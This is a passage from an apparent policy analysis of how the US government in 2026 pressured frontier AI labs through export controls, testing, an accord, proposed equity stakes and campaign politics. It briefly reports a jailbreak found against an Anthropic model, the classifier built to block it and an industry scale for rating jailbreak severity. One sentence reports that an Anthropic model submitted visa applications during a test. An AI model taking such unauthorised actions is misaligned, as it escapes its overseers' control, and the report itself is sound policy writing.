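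Many security experts sided with Anthropic. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the deemed-export controls "just absurd". A group led by Alex Stamos, a prominent security specialist, sent a letter telling the administration that it had taken the best models away from the people defending computer networks. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, agreed with the administration, worried that the models could get into federal and financial systems.

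### What changed before 30 June

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise Amazon's technique. The company says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier alone hardly explains why the government changed its mind.

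On 30 June, the government lifted the controls on both models and Anthropic published a list of commitments. It promised to give officials earlier access to new models, notify them quickly of serious jailbreaks, and show them its reports on malicious users before publication. Anthropic presented these commitments as its own proposals, building on nearly two years of cooperation. Nobody outside the talks can tell how many it would have offered without the order.

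Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave attackers abilities that existing tools did not, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use and was easy for others to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same things. With an agreed scale, officials might have asked for a fix within a few days instead of imposing a ban.

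Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and wanted Congress to create a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had good reason to ask for this after receiving a secret order based on spoken evidence, though a public process would be slower in an emergency.

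### Voluntary testing and the delay of GPT-5.6

In May, the Commerce Department's standards institute had already announced a multi-agency task force to test models before their release, which *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* called a sharp reversal of the White House's earlier hands-off policy. On 2 June, ten days before the order on Fable 5, Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. This order lets developers choose whether to share frontier models with federal agencies before or at release, according to a short briefing by Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a technology company.

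OpenAI reportedly delayed GPT-5.6 in the same month. If sharing models was voluntary, the executive order gave officials no power to demand a delay. They could have asked OpenAI to wait while they tested the model, but OpenAI could legally have refused.

After 12 June, however, a developer that received such a request knew that the government had just barred foreigners from using a competitor's best model. It might treat the request much like an order, and a court would have no document to review. Still, a delay alone is weak evidence of government control, because companies also postpone launches to fix faults or wait for more chips.

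### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. "Super Intelligence" here means AI. Trump signed an executive order the same day telling agencies to use the new term in most official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The Pentagon renamed its AI office to match in November, according to Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

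Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes the accord as a commitment by the companies to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding", but no law requires the companies to follow it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads the public, so breaking a specific promise could have legal consequences. A general promise of good internal controls would be much harder for the FTC to enforce.

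On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton has said that the risk of not being first in AI is high and that a lead would help the country deal with the other dangers. The Force therefore has to supervise the companies while helping them win a race.

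*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October. It has 120 days from then, until about 12 February 2027, to advise on the government's role. At its first meeting, it commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, but did not discuss new laws or rules. Its leaders warned companies not to delay reporting incidents, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test.

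The Force relies on powers that its members already have through their own offices. Andrew Ferguson, one of its leaders, chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Another leader, Emil Michael, called Anthropic hostile in his March memo and will build the system companies use to report hacks and jailbreaks. A company that tells him about a fault in its model may fear that the Pentagon will later use the report to exclude it. This could make companies less candid unless the Force limits how officials may use what they learn.

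The midterm elections of 3 November have not yet changed any of these powers. The new Congress meets in January, about six weeks before the Force's deadline. It could question officials about the June order. It could also pass bills that set rules for blocking a release or narrow the definition of a supply-chain risk, though Trump could veto them.

### Comparing the government's tools

| Tool | Speed | Legal footing | Effect on foreign users | How a company can challenge it |
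|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (threatened) | Three days from threat to deadline | A broad law, but no court has ruled on using it to remove a developer's limits | None directly | In court |
| Supply-chain label | Announced in a day, formal order four days later | Two laws, with one court ruling for Anthropic and one for the Pentagon | None directly | In court, which took six to seven months |
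| Export control | Immediate | Unpublished order; doubtful whether it covers remote use | Loss of access, which spread to Americans too | By applying for a licence or negotiating; courts have a limited role |
| Testing before release | Depends on the developer and the testers | Executive order, voluntary | A delay would affect everyone | By declining |
| White House Accord | No fixed timetable | None beyond ordinary consumer law | None directly | No need, since it is voluntary |

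The export order was the most powerful of these tools, and a lawsuit would have given Anthropic little protection from it. The controls lasted 18 days, while Anthropic's victory in California took about six months. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 about five months after Fable 5, so a case that long could have ended after Fable 5 was no longer its best public model. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules for court review of agency actions. A company can still claim that an order violates the Constitution, but it usually can't ask a judge to decide whether the order was reasonable.

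The supply-chain label gives companies more opportunity to object. The government had to put its reasons in writing, and Lin used those documents to show that the reasons were weak. But a supplier remains excluded during the case unless a court suspends the ban, and other customers may leave in the meantime.

### Can the government direct companies or only block them?

The argument that the US government already controls frontier AI rests mainly on what it did in June. It cut off users' access to a leading model whose training it had not paid for, and lifted the controls only after the developer changed the safeguards. The same method could work on any American model that runs on its developer's servers. Officials can also exploit competition between developers. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, so Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the armed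 forces of AI.

But the Pentagon didn't get what it demanded in February. Anthropic kept both of its limits, and the Pentagon had to start removing a model that Hegseth had praised for its "exquisite capabilities". The Defense Production Act might have let the government force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits, but the Pentagon chose the label instead. Even a successful order might not have produced a reliable weapon. Amodei had objected partly because he thought Claude could not do the job, and improving it enough would have taken more research by staff who might have resigned.

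A government that can block a company's product can also direct what the company does, when the company would rather change the product than lose what the government can take away. This would explain why Anthropic cooperated in June but refused in February. In June it stood to lose every foreign user of its newest models, and it could keep them by adding a classifier that annoyed some programmers. In February it stood to lose an agreement worth about 2% of its revenue and an uncertain amount of other business, but keeping them would have meant giving up limits that it considered part of the reason it exists.

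Hegseth's attempt to ban all dealings between Anthropic and military contractors mattered because few laboratories could survive losing Amazon, Google and Microsoft as suppliers. If such a ban were lawful, the threat of it could make a company accept almost any terms. Lin ruled that Hegseth had no authority to impose the ban. The D.C. Circuit upheld only the exclusion from Pentagon work, but the court's broad definition of a supply-chain risk lets officials threaten many more companies with that exclusion.

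Threats against American companies do not affect open-weight models that others have already released, such as Kimi K3. Officials also cannot obtain a new capability through prohibitions alone. If they want a model for a purpose that no company will accept, they will have to build it themselves with money from Congress.

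## The offer of a government stake in OpenAI and other political bargains

After the US government showed in June 2026 that it could take a leading model off the market, AI companies had more reason to seek its goodwill. They can offer shares, campaign donations or early access to models. In return, officials can offer contracts, loan guarantees, quick permits and rules that competitors find hard to meet. Such a bargain can serve the public, or it can be rent-seeking in the strict sense of pursuing a privilege from the state.

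### What OpenAI reportedly proposed

On 2 July 2026, two days after officials lifted the export controls on Anthropic's models, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. The shares would go into a public fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Other leading AI companies would also contribute 5%. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026), OpenAI would donate the shares, which were worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. In November OpenAI raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). At that valuation, 5% would be worth $62.5 billion.

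Two unnamed people reported the 5% figure and the plan for other companies to match it. They described "early conversations", and it was unclear whether other companies supported the idea (Ziady, 2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*). OpenAI declined to comment to the Financial Times.

OpenAI published a proposal for a "public wealth fund" in April. In June, Trump said the public could "essentially become a partner" in AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders confirmed that he had discussed such a fund with Sam Altman, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*.

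In an interview on 28 September, TIME asked Trump why the government had not taken shares in the laboratories, as it had in the chip-maker Intel. "I might. Maybe I could do that," he replied, though he ruled out nationalising them. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) also reports that Anthropic and the administration had both denied discussing a stake in the company. By early December neither OpenAI nor the government had announced an agreement.

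Trump's advisers also disagree about what to do with any shares. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supports a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would rather put the shares into Trump Accounts, a savings scheme for children, according to a Semafor report cited by Fortune (2026). Either plan would probably need an act of Congress.

### Shares in the profits and votes on decisions

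An ordinary share gives its owner a claim on profits and a vote, but a company can issue shares that carry only the first.

| Arrangement | Claim on profits | Power to decide | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported proposal | 5% of the company, for a public fund | Not settled | No announced agreement |
| Sanders's bill | 50% of each large AI company | Half the votes, and seats on the board | Introduced in June 2026 |
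| Intel stake | About 10% of the company | No board seat and very limited use of its votes | In force since August 2025 |

Voting rights are a sensitive issue at OpenAI because its nonprofit foundation controls the company while owning only about a quarter of it. Issuing new shares without votes would not affect that control, but it would reduce every existing shareholder's percentage stake. If the foundation held 26% before the donation, it would hold 24.7% afterwards.

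Sanders wants the voting power that comes with shares in AI companies as much as the money. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares, on companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party. According to an earlier account in Fortune (2026), the plan would also give the government "equal board seats".

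With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block a shareholder resolution that needs a majority, but could not pass one alone. Shareholders rarely vote on whether to train or release a model, so the commission's board seats would matter more for AI safety. Together, the votes and board seats would let the commission block decisions at every large AI company. Sen. Bernie Sanders intends it to have this power, since he says in his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the public must be able to slow AI down.

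The bill had no cosponsors when he introduced it, and Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January, with margins of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Those majorities are too small to override a Trump veto.

The Intel stake is almost entirely financial. In August 2025 the government received 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion, and CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that it got no seat on the board. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. According to Fortune (2026), Trump says he asked Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, for the shares "for free". This is half true, because the $8.9 billion came from grants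 that the previous administration had awarded to Intel but not yet paid, and those grants had not required Intel to give up shares.

### What the public would get

Altman argues that a public stake is the best way to share the profits from AI. The government's stake in Intel, which was worth more than $50 billion by May 2026 (Malay Mail, 2026), supports the financial case for this. But the gain is only on paper until the government sells the shares, and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* points out that chip stocks rose broadly over the same period. Intel is also a favorable example. Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* counts 41 companies in which the administration has taken or announced a stake, and 22 of those deals had only been announced.

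A 5% stake in OpenAI, divided among about 340 million Americans, would be worth $184 each. If the fund paid out 5% of its value every year, each person would receive about $9 a year. Alaska can pay its residents $1,000 a year because its fund has $89 billion for roughly 740,000 people, or $120,000 each. Contributions from Anthropic and other companies would raise the American payment, but it would still be far below Alaska's.

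Sanders estimates that his fund would hold $7 trillion. A 5% payout would be $350 billion a year, which does work out at just over $1,000 a person. The fund would have to sell shares to raise this money, because companies that lose money or reinvest their profits pay little or nothing in dividends. Every year, it would need to sell more than four times as much stock as Anthropic sold in its record-breaking listing. The $7 trillion estimate also depends on investors valuing the companies as highly after the government took half the votes.

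A stake might also make AI companies more acceptable to people who fear losing their jobs to AI. Investors who spoke to Axios were cynical about this, and one who owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic called the offer a "political move" to win the administration's favour. In May, when the government's stake in Intel had already made tens of billions of dollars, Trump asked, "Do I get credit for it? Does anybody even know I did that?" If the public hardly noticed a gain of that size, a $9 cheque seems unlikely to change many minds about AI.

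Anthropic instead promised in October to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholder approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). The fund will be a limited-liability company that Anthropic owns. The government would get no stake in Anthropic, but Anthropic would decide who benefits, and the public would have no legal claim on the fund. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* explains that such a fund can pay individuals directly, which a charity generally can't, but that it discloses less and has no required minimum payout.

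### The government as owner, regulator and customer

The main objection to public ownership is that the government would also regulate the company, buy its products and sometimes forbid it to release a model. If delaying a dangerous model for several months reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, a fund with 5% of the company would lose $6.25 billion at the November valuation. A government that owned shares only in OpenAI would also gain by approving OpenAI's models quickly and delaying Anthropic's.

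If every laboratory contributed the same percentage, officials would have less reason to favour one of them but more reason to protect the whole industry's profits. This is because price competition between OpenAI and Anthropic would hurt the fund even though it helped customers, and a safety rule that slowed every company would also hurt the fund.

One reply to the concern about a conflict of interest is that the government already takes 21% of corporate profits through federal tax, and few people think this prevents it from regulating companies. A 5% stake would give the public 5% of the remaining 79%, which raises its total claim to about 25%. On this view, a small stake adds little conflict, but it also adds little money, and Congress could raise the same amount with a slightly higher tax. A 50% stake would raise the total to about 60% and make the conflict much more serious. The commissioners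 in Sanders's bill would have to pursue both public safety and financial solvency.

The price of a government's shares moves the day officials announce a decision, while tax receipts respond slowly and depend on the whole economy. A president can also negotiate a stake with a single company, whereas a tax applies to every profitable one. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, has asked who would win a contract if the Pentagon owned shares in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price. The Cato Institute notes that the Senate Armed Services Committee has acknowledged a "high possibility for distorting markets or corruption" when Pentagon officials handle tools such as loans and equity stakes. The committee's defence bill would nevertheless let the Pentagon buy shares until 2037 in suppliers of minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries, a list that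 does not include AI laboratories.

Less than a month after the government became a shareholder in Intel, Nvidia announced that it would invest $5 billion in the company. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the administration had not been directly involved, and Nvidia had business reasons for the deal. But Nvidia also needed export licences from the same administration, so it had a reason to help a company the government partly owned even if nobody asked it to. Outsiders can't separate these motives. That uncertainty is a drawback of the government's stake, because competitors can't be sure they are getting equal treatment.

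The government's influence over a company doesn't depend much on owning it. Trump publicly demanded that Tan resign two weeks before the Intel deal, when the government had no shares. In November 2026, Huang resigned during a scandal and Nvidia's board said it did not intend to bring him back. According to Lau and colleagues, the board reinstated him within a week, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. The government owned no part of Nvidia either, but it does have a financial interest in the company's exports. A January 2026 rule gives the government a share of the proceeds from some chip sales to China, according to Mint's *Maybe I should do it*. That is a sharper conflict of interest than the Intel stake, because officials who decide whether a sale endangers national security know that the government earns money only if they approve it.

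Whether OpenAI's offer amounts to rent-seeking depends on what it would get in return. If a company faced, for example, a 10% chance of a government decision that would halve its value, its expected loss would be 5%, so its owners would lose nothing on average by giving away 5% of the shares to remove that risk. The offer was reported while the White House was deciding how widely OpenAI could release GPT-5.6, which encouraged suspicion of rent-seeking. But Altman had reportedly raised the idea in 2025, and OpenAI published its wealth-fund proposal in April, before officials had restricted any model. The terms of a deal would be better evidence than the dates. A donation of non-voting shares to an independent fund, with no promises about regulation, would look like a gift, but if contributing companies then got faster approvals than others, they would be buying a privilege.

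### The federal backstop

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said at a Wall Street Journal event that the federal government could provide a "backstop", a guarantee that would make it cheaper to borrow for AI chips. Within hours she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point. Altman said that if OpenAI made bad bets, "the market, not the government," should deal with it. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI.

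Nine days before Friar spoke, OpenAI asked the White House in a letter for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" to expand industrial capacity. The letter only partly contradicts Altman's denial, although The Decoder presents it as a contradiction. OpenAI requested that support for manufacturers, and Altman said the company had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories, not for its own data centres. But OpenAI also asked the government in the letter to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, which would have helped the company far more directly.

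The public-interest reason for such support is that the United States depends heavily on chips from Taiwan, and private lenders have no reason to pay for national security. The borrower benefits from cheaper credit. If a guarantee lowered the interest rate on $100 billion of debt by two percentage points, the borrower would save $2 billion a year and taxpayers would carry the risk of default. A government would give away little if it charged a fee equal to its expected losses, but it would subsidise whoever qualified if it charged nothing. The fee and the eligibility rules are therefore better evidence than speeches of whether the guarantee is a favour. OpenAI never got a guarantee for its data centres, and a remark withdrawn the same day is weak evidence that it campaigned for one.

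Some critics fear that a public stake would act as a backstop, because the government might rescue OpenAI to protect its shares. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* raises this possibility. Protecting the shares seems a weak motive by itself, since it would make little sense to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to save a holding worth $62.5 billion. With or without a stake, a president would be more likely to rescue OpenAI because its failure would harm lenders, cloud companies and the stock market. The stake might still make a rescue easier to defend in public. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could find the money elsewhere.

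The government can also help AI companies without spending money. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, published in *The Nation*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser regulation, tax relief or protection from competition. They apply the covert label to an energy and permitting bill that the Senate passed in November 2026, and to a White House request on 12 November that agencies limit liability for cybersecurity incidents.

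Faster permits for power lines would help other electricity users as well as AI companies. A limit on liability, by contrast, would leave victims of a hack by an AI agent to bear more of the losses and give the developer less reason to prevent another. The White House says the liability rules are out of date, and it may be right. But it would be rent-seeking if AI companies had lobbied for a limit that protected them at the victims' expense.

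### Safety laws that companies support

Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 to create an agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability. Licensing could stop a reckless developer before it did any harm, but it could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. A $10 million audit would cost a start-up with $50 million in sales a fifth of its revenue, but OpenAI earns $10 million in a few hours.

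Altman said at the time that smaller companies should be exempt. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI had more competitors by then, so if it had wanted licensing as a barrier to them, it should have wanted it more. His reversal fits better with the explanation that OpenAI supported strict rules while they were hypothetical and disliked them once they might delay its products.

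OpenAI's record on state law supports the same conclusion. In 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of very expensive models to assess catastrophic risks and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. The governor vetoed the bill. On 4 November 2026, the day after Democrats won Congress, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for enforceable safety standards, independent assessments and ways to shut down dangerous systems. Jolyen reports in *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election* that Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, questioned this support because of the company's earlier opposition. OpenAI has since backed several state safety laws, so it may have changed its mind.

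A company's response to a specific federal bill would be a better test of its support for mandatory audits than an essay. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is revising a bill that would expand incident reporting, add audits for AI systems that help build their successors, and leave stricter state laws in force. Its audits would be compulsory, unlike those in the White House Accord. A company that supports mandatory audits in principle but lobbies against every bill that contains them probably wants credit for supporting audits without having to undergo them.

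Some companies have supported rules that would bind them. Elon Musk backed California's SB 1047, although it would have covered xAI. Anthropic first asked for amendments that reduced the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". In 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the law is unlikely to have been designed to keep out start-ups.

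Supporting SB 53 required little sacrifice from Anthropic, however. The company already published a safety policy, and the law's largest fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic also gains when competitors have to spend money on precautions it already takes. This benefit is not a privilege, since any competitor can meet the same standard. It may even be Anthropic's sincere reason for supporting the law, because a cautious company can take more precautions when its rivals must take them too.

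### Campaign money

Leading the Future, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums, started in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It wants one national AI law instead of separate state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

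Both sides can defend their position on public-interest grounds. A developer that must comply with fifty states' laws may spend more on lawyers than on safety, and a company that takes AI risks seriously should presumably want legislators who do too. But both also stand to gain. Investors in AI companies profit from lighter rules, and Anthropic profits from rules that its own practices already satisfy.

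One of the first candidates Leading the Future opposed was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Early advertisements attacked his past work at the software company Palantir instead of the law. This shows that the donors thought the law was a poor campaign issue, but not whether they opposed it out of self-interest. The policy they want matters more than their advertisements. A uniform national law, however weak, would give the donors no advantage over a new AI company that had donated nothing. An exemption written for particular companies would be a privilege in Krueger's sense, but a uniform law would not, even if it harmed the public.

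Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports Trump. If the donation was meant to spare OpenAI from official scrutiny, it failed, since the White House still asked the company in June 2026 to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Nobody can know whether, without the donation, officials would have treated OpenAI as they treated Anthropic.

These sums are tiny compared with what is at stake. The amount Leading the Future raised in 2025 equals 0.01% of OpenAI's November valuation, which fits Tullock's later suspicion that democracies lose little to spending on rent-seeking. If the donations secured a bad law, however, it could cost the public far more than the donations themselves. When two groups pay for opposing advertisements, part of each side's spending only offsets the other's.
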